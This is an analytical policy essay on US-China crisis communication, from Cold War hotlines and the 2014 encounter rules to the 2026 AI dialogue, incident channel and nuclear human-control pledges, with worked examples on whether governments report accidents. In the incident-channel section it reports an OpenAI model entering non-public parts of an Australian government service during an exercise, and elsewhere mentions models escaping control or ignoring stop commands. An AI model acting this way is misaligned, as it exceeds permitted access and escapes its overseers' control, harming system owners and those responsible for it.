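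The Defence Telephone Link worked better in the winter of 2020–21. American officials had learned that Chinese commanders feared an attack around the presidential election. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to tell his counterpart that no surprise attack was coming, and that he would call first if the United States were going to attack. Milley later told the Senate that the Chinese side had asked for a second call, which took place on 8 January 2021.

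Milley's denial proved little by itself, and keeping his promise to call first would have been foolish. But the Chinese general could check the message against what his own forces saw, such as whether American ships and bombers were preparing for war. The request for a second call suggests that he found the first one useful, or at least that he was still worried.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks, including the yearly meetings on safety at sea, but did not formally close the telephone lines. Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. Ruhl cites the balloon as an example of China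 ignoring crisis channels, but China's defence ministry publicly explained the refusal, saying the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

By China's account, the balloon was also an accident. Beijing said publicly that it was a civilian airship blown off course by the wind, but only after the Pentagon had revealed the balloon's presence.

China was more willing to give notice of a missile test. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test there in 44 years. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, called this a good step, and asked for a regular notification arrangement. Japan said China had not told it about the launch. China had its own reason to explain the launch, since a lone missile rising from Hainan could have alarmed American warning crews. But it chose which countries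 to tell, and it remained free to give no notice of its next test.

China signed an agreement on launch notices with Russia in 2009 and extended it in 2020. It has avoided a similar standing duty towards the United States, so the obstacle is probably its relations with Washington rather than launch notices as such.

### Whose count?

The 2014 rules should be easier to assess, because pilots and captains from the two countries encounter each other often. In October 2023 the US Defense Department reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before. The total was nearly 300 when it included the aircraft of allies and partners. American officers compiled these figures and decided which intercepts counted as risky. The department published photographs and videos of some encounters, which make those cases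 more convincing, but outsiders still can't check the total.

Each side has counted what it considers the provocation, which for China is the American flights themselves. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a research group in Beijing, estimated that large American reconnaissance planes made about 1,000 flights over that sea in 2023. Dividing the Pentagon's figure by this one would not show how often an American flight met a dangerous response, because the Pentagon's count covers a wider region and more kinds of aircraft. China's defence ministry also answered the American videos with one of its own, which it said showed the destroyer *Ralph Johnson* harassing Chinese ships that August.

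American commanders reported that the risky intercepts largely stopped after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. If so, the rules cannot explain the change, because they stayed the same. The pattern fits the view of Admiral Samuel Paparo, quoted by Winkler, that Chinese crews had followed orders to be more aggressive in the hope that American forces would leave. Rules of conduct can restrain reckless pilots, but they do much less when the pilots' superiors want the recklessness.

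The Soviet reviews sometimes dealt with recklessness of the first kind. Winkler cites an American diplomat who said that at one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promised to punish him. The two navies kept such discussions secret. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would make a similar admission now that commanders learn of alleged misconduct from social media. Both governments now publicize incidents, which puts pressure on the offender but makes a quiet apology harder.

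### Seat belts and speeding

American officials generally see an open line as always useful to both sides, especially when relations are bad. Chinese officials have more often treated talks as conditional on American behaviour. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in November 2024, the first breakdown in these talks for a year. Beijing said Washington could not harm China's interests over Taiwan and expect military exchanges to continue as normal. The yearly maritime meeting still took place that month, so talks between officers continued.

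China also objects to the rules themselves. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer crossed 150 yards in front of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. The next day Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' coasts. On this view, the danger comes from the American presence, and rules that make it safer also make it easier to continue. Chinese analysts have compared such rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

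The argument has merit. Suppose that American planes make 1,000 flights a year near China, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious accident. The two countries can expect one accident every ten years. If rules halve the risk and the number of flights stays the same, they can expect one every twenty years. But if American commanders feel safer and raise the number of flights to 1,500, they can expect one every thirteen years or so. The United States gains more intelligence and fewer accidents. China also gets fewer accidents, but it has to accept 20,000 extra flights for each one avoided, and it might reasonably reject that bargain.

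These figures are invented, and the objection holds only if flights increase. The demand for intelligence and the number of available aircraft probably matter more to an American commander than the 2014 rules. The rules also make China's own crews safer, and the only person who died in the 2001 collision was Chinese. Not all Chinese officers reject the Soviet model. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, has cited the 1972 agreement as a good example of how to manage the risks of competition.

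Some Americans have had their own reasons for opposing a closer copy of that agreement. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, the two countries' readings of the law of the sea are "diametrically opposed". Coastal states have rights to fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles, and China holds that it also has some control over foreign military activity in these waters. The United States considers them open to its warships and surveillance planes. If a Chinese ship drives off an American one, the American captain may therefore think the Chinese ship is breaking the rules, while the Chinese captain thinks he is responding to an intrusion.

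Washington and Moscow had less trouble with this because both had navies that operated around the world and wanted the freedom to do so. Their worst later clash, off Crimea in 1988, happened in waters where they disagreed about that freedom. China's interests may be moving the same way. Its navy sent a surveillance ship to watch an American-led exercise off Hawaii in 2014, and it would gain little from a general ban on such visits. The American article also objects that an accord would give undeserved prestige to a Chinese navy with no global reach, but that argument is weaker today than it was in the early 2010s.

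It also objected that an agreement between navies would not cover most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships, and this objection has held up better. Those vessels belonged to law-enforcement agencies or were fishing trawlers and small cargo ships, so a government could keep every promise its navy had made and still use a trawler to obstruct a ship.

### When silence pays

Neglecting a hotline hurts a government only if it wants to talk, and China can gain by refusing. If American commanders are unsure how Beijing will react to an incident, they may keep farther from China's coast. Refusing also punishes Washington, which has usually wanted the talks more. The payoff from breaking the accord (T) is then higher than the payoff from keeping it (R), so the accord is no longer self-enforcing.

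Better detection cannot repair this. Washington knows at once when nobody takes its call, so the chance of detection, q, is already 1, and inspectors would find only that the equipment works. But Washington has no good penalty within the accord. If it stops answering too, China gets the silence it had chosen. P, the payoff after the accord breaks down, is then no lower than R, so the threat of ending cooperation would not deter China.

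Refusing a call does make war slightly more likely. If Beijing thinks a war would be 10,000 times as bad as the political benefit of one refusal is good, it gains from refusing as long as that adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of war. When Wei declined Austin's call, the balloon was already in the sea and neither government seemed ready to fight over it. In the winter of 2020–21, by contrast, Chinese commanders feared an attack and asked for a call themselves. The missile notice of 2024 also protected China from a mistake that could have been very harmful.

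On this reading, China would answer in the most serious emergencies, when it matters most. But the evidence comes from a handful of public episodes, and a crisis may become serious only because nobody talked at the start. Officials who use a line mainly when relations are good also get little practice using it in a crisis.

Some of the silence may have been involuntary. Chinese officers cannot easily speak to foreigners until the party leadership has agreed on a position, and a faster hotline does not shorten that process. In 2001, the leadership first had to find out what had happened.

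Winkler attributes the broken contacts to the level at which the agreements were made. The American navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their heads of government. The agreements with China are between defence ministries, and China's central government can order its ministry to suspend them. It has done so several times, usually over Taiwan. The Soviet reviews continued through the worst years of the 1980s, although the Americans postponed one by six months in 1985 after a Soviet sentry killed an American major in East Germany. Winkler suggests an agreement between the two presidents, which would make a suspension more embarrassing. However, Jiang declined to use the leaders' hotline, which was already at that level.

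The United States has also used military contacts as a sanction. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest at Chinese activities in the South China Sea. But Washington has usually tried to keep crisis lines out of such protests, which Beijing has not always done.

### The summits of 2026

Military communication improved in 2026 along with the political relationship. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to seek "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets this phrase as referring to politics and economics as much as military power. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, although the phrase sounds like a reference to it.

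Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a more specific promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese announcement lists this promise after the eight numbered results, which include the channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the stress on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

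Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to continue the work. The American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes practical measures, including additional channels and quicker ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), first mentioned the consensus between the two presidents and then the need to avoid miscalculation. These accounts still reflect the old disagreement, in which the United States treats crisis communication as a tool and China treats it as a product of good relations.

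*США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the Russian magazine Profile's summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting, attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration, so Beijing may not have been the main cause of delay this time. Negotiators were trying to finish before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither military reported a signature after that month's talks.

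In Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship. They also joined President Putin in a declaration that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but included no hotline or duty to announce missile launches. The declaration set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the summit, Xi also called for crisis communication mechanisms and keeping channels open at all levels.

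The two navies met in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed the past year's conduct under the 2014 rules, but it gives no figures for incidents. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that the two sides needed to refine the rules regularly and improve their hotlines. His position is much closer to the American view than Li's advice to stay away.

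These meetings took place while both presidents wanted good relations, so they are weak evidence of how either government would act in a quarrel. The announcements did not say whether the new memorandum would require officers to answer a call within a set time, or whether either side could suspend it in protest. A collision a week after the United States announced another large arms sale to Taiwan would be a better test.

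## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and which parts would enforce themselves?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel. They had also declared in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and an American minister had reported a broader promise about military AI. None of this is a treaty or limits what either country may build, and no published text provides a way to check compliance.

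### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

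Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2022, but China had not joined them.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The presidents agreed to begin discussions between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), but they signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

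China gained a new reason to talk that spring. Anthropic had given only a limited group access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Beijing first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American companies would develop such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

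The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Each country still suspected that talk of AI catastrophe served the other's interests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of scaremongering to help the United States.

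Xi visited Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, neither of which would slow any company in either country.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the wider summit to oppose global rules that might constrain the technology. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) notes that the two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which had not taken place as of 5 December.

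### Two texts for one agreement

The September agreement consists of two statements. The American one is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council (its cabinet) and foreign ministry published the Chinese one a day later.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
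| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the Chinese text uses the ordinary term for AI. Both governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who did not want to report an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not an SI incident.

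The two texts also give slightly different dates for the next exchange. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Neither text specifies the rank of the officials who should attend or promises any exchange after the next one.

Neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place. They had not given a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, mentioned only that the governments had scheduled it for November. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the session. Washington may also count the presidents' conversation as the session, because Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In any case,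 the first of these promises to fall due has produced no public result.

### A meeting and a line

An accord can work without inspectors if a breach brings no gain, if the other side would notice a breach without searching, or if the other side can monitor compliance from outside. The dialogue meets the second condition because each government would know if the other skipped a meeting. It meets the first only while relations are good, since China has often cancelled military talks to punish Washington and could do the same here. The Geneva talks lapsed without either government breaking a promise, because neither had committed to a schedule.

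Keeping the dialogue going would also be a modest achievement, because the dialogue obliges the two governments only to exchange views. They could do so every November without changing anything else, so it has very little depth in the sense Downs and colleagues used for treaties.

The incident channel's equipment should be easier to maintain. A line and a few duty officers cost almost nothing compared with either country's spending on AI, so the line itself could last without inspection for the same reasons as the 1963 hotline.

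A government can keep the line working and still leave a call unanswered, as China has done with telephone links, or say nothing about an incident. Warning satellites will detect an unannounced missile launch, but a foreign government may never learn that a model escaped its developer's control for a day and then stopped. Keeping the line open may therefore enforce itself even if reporting incidents does not. Whether a government would report its own accident depends on incentives that a working line does not change.

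### The nuclear promise

The Lima statement concerns human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaders have strong reasons to want anyway. No president gains from a machine that could start a nuclear war without his approval. The Soviet Union came close to building one in the 1980s, when it feared that an American strike might kill its leaders within minutes. Its Perimeter system could transmit launch orders if they were dead, but only after duty officers in a bunker took the final step. The designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

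Only this self-interest would hold each government to the promise, because a breach would be very hard to detect. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not whether software or an officer would give the order to fire. Even an inspector in the command post might see an officer at a desk and still not know whether the computer could act without him. Spies or defectors might reveal a breach, but the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret for years.

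The promise therefore depends on how leaders weigh a late response against a mistaken launch. If they consider a mistaken launch and a failure to retaliate equally bad, automation makes sense only when an attack too fast for humans to answer is more likely than a false launch by the machine. A country with missile submarines at sea can answer an attack hours later, so it has little to gain from automation. A government that plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones arrive is under more pressure to automate, and the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards such a posture.

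The Lima text also leaves out much of what AI might do, because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can keep control over that decision while a computer supplies everything he knows about the attack. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider promise, which covered actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 percent. A president who has five minutes to decide and knows only that the system is right on 99.99 percent of days could easily believe that an attack is almost certainly under way, even though he has full control over the decision.

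### "Major military actions"

Bessent reported the broader promise on American television the day after the Shenzhen summit. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later described the rule as applying to the launch of major operations.

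These promises differ in scope. The first would cover a drone choosing a truck to hit, while the last might cover only the start of a campaign. Bessent also spoke of humans being *involved*, which is weaker than the control promised in Lima. An officer who switches on an air-defence system in the morning is involved in everything it shoots at that afternoon, even if the officer doesn't control each shot.

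It is also unclear whether China accepts his account. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi calls for AI to remain always under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions or say that the presidents agreed to this. He had said much the same in Washington. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The Lima statement has better support because both governments put it in writing.

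Existing policies would let each country claim to comply already. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China described the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable. Few armed forces would want the weapons it described, whose features included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed human expectations.

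The wide version of the promise is hard to keep because a crew can be too slow to stop a missile. Suppose a warship makes 100 wartime voyages and comes under missile attack on ten of them, and in three of those attacks the crew would respond too late. An automatic defence would save the ship all three times but would also shoot down one friendly aircraft over the 100 voyages. A captain who thinks losing an aircraft is as bad as losing the ship will choose the automatic setting. In peacetime, if an attack comes once in 10,000 voyages, the same setting would cause more than 300 times as many losses as it prevented. Both navies would therefore keep humans in charge in peacetime even without an agreement, and both would be tempted to switch to the automatic setting when a war began.

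If faster weapons give an advantage over a rival whose crews still wait for approval, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each side would need about an 11 percent chance per round of catching a breach for the promise to hold. That seems unlikely in peacetime, because an operator can change in software whether a weapon waits for approval. Battle would provide some evidence, since a drone swarm that chose new targets within a tenth of a second could not have waited for a human, but by then the promise would have failed.

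A ban on machines starting a war is much easier to keep but changes little, because no government wants its computers to launch an invasion it has not ordered. The narrow promise might still be useful if it gave generals grounds for refusing a system that could escalate a border clash on its own. For that, the two governments would need to say what counts as a "major" action. Schelling advised drawing such lines by kind, as in "no machine fires a nuclear weapon", rather than by degree, as in "no machine takes a major action".

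### Swapping tests

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement does not mention testing, so this is so far only an American expectation. Abiri also wants the dialogue to cover what developers must do before release, since a notice about an incident comes only after something has gone wrong.

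Each country would benefit if the other's models were safer, because a system that escapes control in one can do damage in the other. But some tests are dangerous to share. To find out whether a model can break into a power station's computers, evaluators have to draw out its full hacking ability, and the same techniques would help an attacker. A detailed test may also reveal how far ahead the country's best model is. Bessent has argued that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is hard to reconcile with helping China evaluate them.

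None of the three conditions ensures that both governments share fully. One could accept useful methods and send back ones of little use, and its rival could not see what it had held back. The recipient can at least try out what it receives, for example by checking whether a test for deception works on its own models.

Exchanging methods one at a time would reduce the incentive to cheat. Suppose each side has ten methods, and sharing one is a gain of 3 for the recipient and a loss of 1 for the sender. If they swap all ten at once, each side gains 20 if both are honest, but a side that sends nothing while its rival is honest gains 30. If they swap one at a time and stop when either side cheats, holding back the first method saves 1 but forfeits 18 from the other nine exchanges. A side would still gain by holding back the last method, but new models need new tests, so neither side would know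 which exchange was the last.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting similarly small, by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. He also warned that distrust could delay even this, according to EconoTimes. Methods for checking whether a model ignores a command to stop would be good candidates, since a rival could learn little from them about building a stronger model or attacking a network.

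### What the channel leaves undefined

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, but each side has published only one sentence on its terms. The Cold War notification agreements were much more precise.

| | Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | Launch-notification agreement (1988) | AI incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Nuclear accidents and unexplained signals that could lead to war | Every launch of a long-range ballistic missile | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
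| When | Immediately | At least 24 hours before launch | Not stated |
| By what route | Hotline, if urgent | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Not stated |
| What happens next | The owner of the weapon tries to make it harmless | The notice stays valid for four days | Not stated |

Bessent has said that the channel is for "serious" incidents, but he has not said what makes an incident serious. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. If the duty to report depends on harm, this incident probably falls below the threshold, and any harm was not to China. If it depends on a developer losing control of a model, Beijing should perhaps have heard about the incident immediately, because the same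 model might have entered a Chinese system next.

A low threshold also has a drawback. If companies in one country had 1,000 minor incidents and two dangerous ones in a year, reporting them all would send the other side about 19 notices a week, and the officers reading them would soon stop paying attention. The two governments might do better to agree on a list of examples than on a definition, much as their navies banned particular manoeuvres after particular encounters. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to EconoTimes, he sees the same danger in the lack of a common understanding of how to respond.

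Who staffs the channel matters because the people who first learn of an incident will often work for a company. Bessent's Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but a finance ministry is an odd place to receive an overnight warning of a cyberattack. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch never got past the Russian foreign ministry. A warning from an American developer might have to pass through an American agency, the two ends of the channel and a Chinese ministry before reaching the engineers who could act on it. If each of those five handovers worked 95 percent of the time, the warning would arrive only 77 percent of the time.

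The texts also do not specify which communication line covers military accidents involving AI. The September announcement promised a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces. If an American autonomous boat stopped obeying orders near a Chinese port, it would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and someone would have to decide which line to use while the boat was still moving.

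The timing of notifications is harder to settle for AI than it was for missiles, because a government can give a day's notice of a planned test but cannot announce an accident in advance. Bessent has spoken of swift notification, but the time allowed might start when a company first notices strange behaviour, when it understands the cause, or when it tells its government, and these could be days apart.

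Nothing public describes what a government should do when it receives an alert. It might disconnect its networks, offer help, or ask for identifying details that its engineers could use to look for copies of the model. The sender's duties are equally unclear. Under the 1971 agreement, a government whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident must do everything it can to make the weapon harmless. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to shut the model down. A government could order this if the model runs only on its developer's machines, but not after thousands of people in other countries have downloaded it.

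## Would a government report its own AI accident?

Proposals for an AI hotline often combine three duties that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is keeping a line open, which reveals nothing. Giving notice of a planned act, such as a missile test, does reveal something, but the government knows the facts beforehand, picks the day, and can cancel the test if it would rather not explain it. Admitting an accident is the hardest, because the government may not yet know what happened, the officials who do know may fear for their jobs, and a rival would learn from the notice that something important had failed.

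Warning a rival about someone else's AI is easier than reporting an accident with one's own. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* notes that American and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings of potential threats before the September summit. If criminals in a third country were misusing a model, either government could alert the other without embarrassment. The incident channel could carry useful warnings like this for years before either side had to admit a failure of its own.

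### What silence saves

Suppose a government loses 10 units by admitting an accident, counting the embarrassment, the weakness it exposes and any sanctions that follow. If it stays silent and the other side finds out anyway, it loses the same 10, plus 5 for having hidden the accident, plus its expected loss if the other side mistakes the accident for an attack.

| Accident | Chance the other side finds out | Expected loss from a mistaken response | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
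|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes within its developer's own network | 10% | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| A model damages a foreign company's systems | 90% | 0 | 13.5 | 10 |
| A model enters a rival's military network | 50% | 20 | 17.5 | 10 |

The 20 in the last row could stand for a 2 percent chance of a clash with a loss of 1,000. With no danger of a mistaken response, the government should report only if the other side has more than a two-thirds chance of finding out. The danger in the last row lowers that threshold to about 29 percent.

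The table leaves out the other country's gain from a notice because the reporting government does not receive that gain. If early warning of the first accident would save the other country 30, reporting it would make the two countries together better off by 20, but the government that had the accident would still do better to say nothing.

Reciprocity could change this. If each country has one such accident a year and both report, each gains 30 from the other's warning and loses 10 by reporting its own. A country that hides its accident while its rival reports gains 30 and loses nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. By the detection formula given earlier, with *d* at 0.9, reporting can last even if only about 6 percent of hidden accidents come to light. But this result depends on both countries having similar numbers of accidents. If American companies had four a year and Chinese companies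 had one, the United States would lose 40 a year by reporting and gain only 30 from China's warnings, so it would prefer no reporting at all. American developers have the most capable models, so they could well have more accidents.

These figures are invented, and they also treat a government as one person, when in practice an official has to report the accident to a superior. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, cites a researcher's explanation of why China's military refused the American call about the balloon. According to the researcher, the impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame for a mistake, or to avoid being the person who reports it upwards. An official who hides an accident protects his own career but exposes the whole country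 to the risk of a misunderstanding.

A missile accident in 2022 shows how strong such pressures can be. On 9 March India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan had tracked it, both countries have nuclear weapons, and their military operations chiefs had a hotline, so the table would predict an immediate call. India acknowledged the accident only on 11 March, a day after Pakistan's army announced it, and Pakistan complained that India had not warned it. India may have needed time to establish what had happened. It later dismissed three officers.

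### Three accidents in one country

Soviet and Russian accidents provide a rough test of whether governments report what others will see anyway. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals. Almost all the fallout landed on Soviet territory, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried the fallout abroad. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, went off when a worker walked past it. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

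Some of the delay began inside the Soviet Union. The plant's first reports to Moscow understated the radiation and said the reactor was intact, and the authorities did not begin to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat until about 36 hours after the accident. But Soviet leaders knew enough to evacuate the town a day before they told anyone abroad.

The Soviet Union's silence delayed protective measures in other countries. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland, relying on its own measurements and foreign news, began handing out iodine on the evening of 29 April and eventually treated more than ten million children. A Soviet warning on the first day would have allowed it to start much sooner, but the Soviet Union would have gained little from giving one, apart from some goodwill.

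Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. A party must give notice "forthwith" if an accident may spread radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that helps other states predict where the material will go. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention has no inspectors, but many countries run radiation monitors for their own reasons, and these can detect a large release.

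In the autumn of 2017 these monitors detected the radioactive metal ruthenium-106 over much of Europe. Scientists used wind patterns to trace it to the southern Urals and considered Mayak the likely source. Russia denied an accident there, and no country has admitted to the release. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report even if the material was its own. This case suggests that the table should use the chance that others can trace an accident to its owner, which may be much lower than the chance that they notice something. Foreign investigators would also have trouble tracing a rogue AI agent to its owner if it worked through rented computers in several countries.

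### Disease: a deadline and a penalty

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China was slow to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. The earliest known patient fell ill in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, a day after the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease in Guangdong.

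Under the revised regulations, a government must report an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials do not have to decide whether the outbreak is an emergency. The government has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

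Covid-19 tested this procedure in China, whose silence about SARS had inspired it. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a statement about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The delay was far shorter than with SARS, and the right to follow up unofficial reports probably helped. But China did not promptly share the virus's genome sequence, which other countries needed to make tests. Chinese laboratories had the sequence by about 2 January. A team in Shanghai published it on 11 January without waiting for official approval, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. A government can thus meet much of a duty to notify while withholding the most useful details.

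South Africa's experience shows why a government might hesitate to report. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant, and the government reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the United States and the European Union had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The regulations tell governments not to restrict travel more than the evidence requires, but the WHO cannot enforce this. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. The country had little to gain from waiting, since laboratories elsewhere would have found Omicron within days. A government would have more reason to keep quiet if it had the only laboratory able to detect the problem. An AI developer is close to that position when its own model misbehaves.

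### The cyber channel of 2013

The closest precedent for the AI channel is an arrangement on cyberattacks that Presidents Obama and Putin announced on 17 June 2013. Specialists in the two countries would exchange technical information about malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent enquiries about incidents, and a telephone line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council. The aim was to stop either side from mistaking an incident for an attack by the other.

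The first publicly reported use of the risk reduction centres for this purpose came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. The United States told Russia that it had detected malicious activity from Russian servers against election systems and warned it to stop. American officials later told *The Washington Post* that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation. The equipment worked, and the message may have had some effect as a warning, but it did not clear up a misunderstanding. The United States believed that the operation was deliberate, and Russia had no reason to confirm this.

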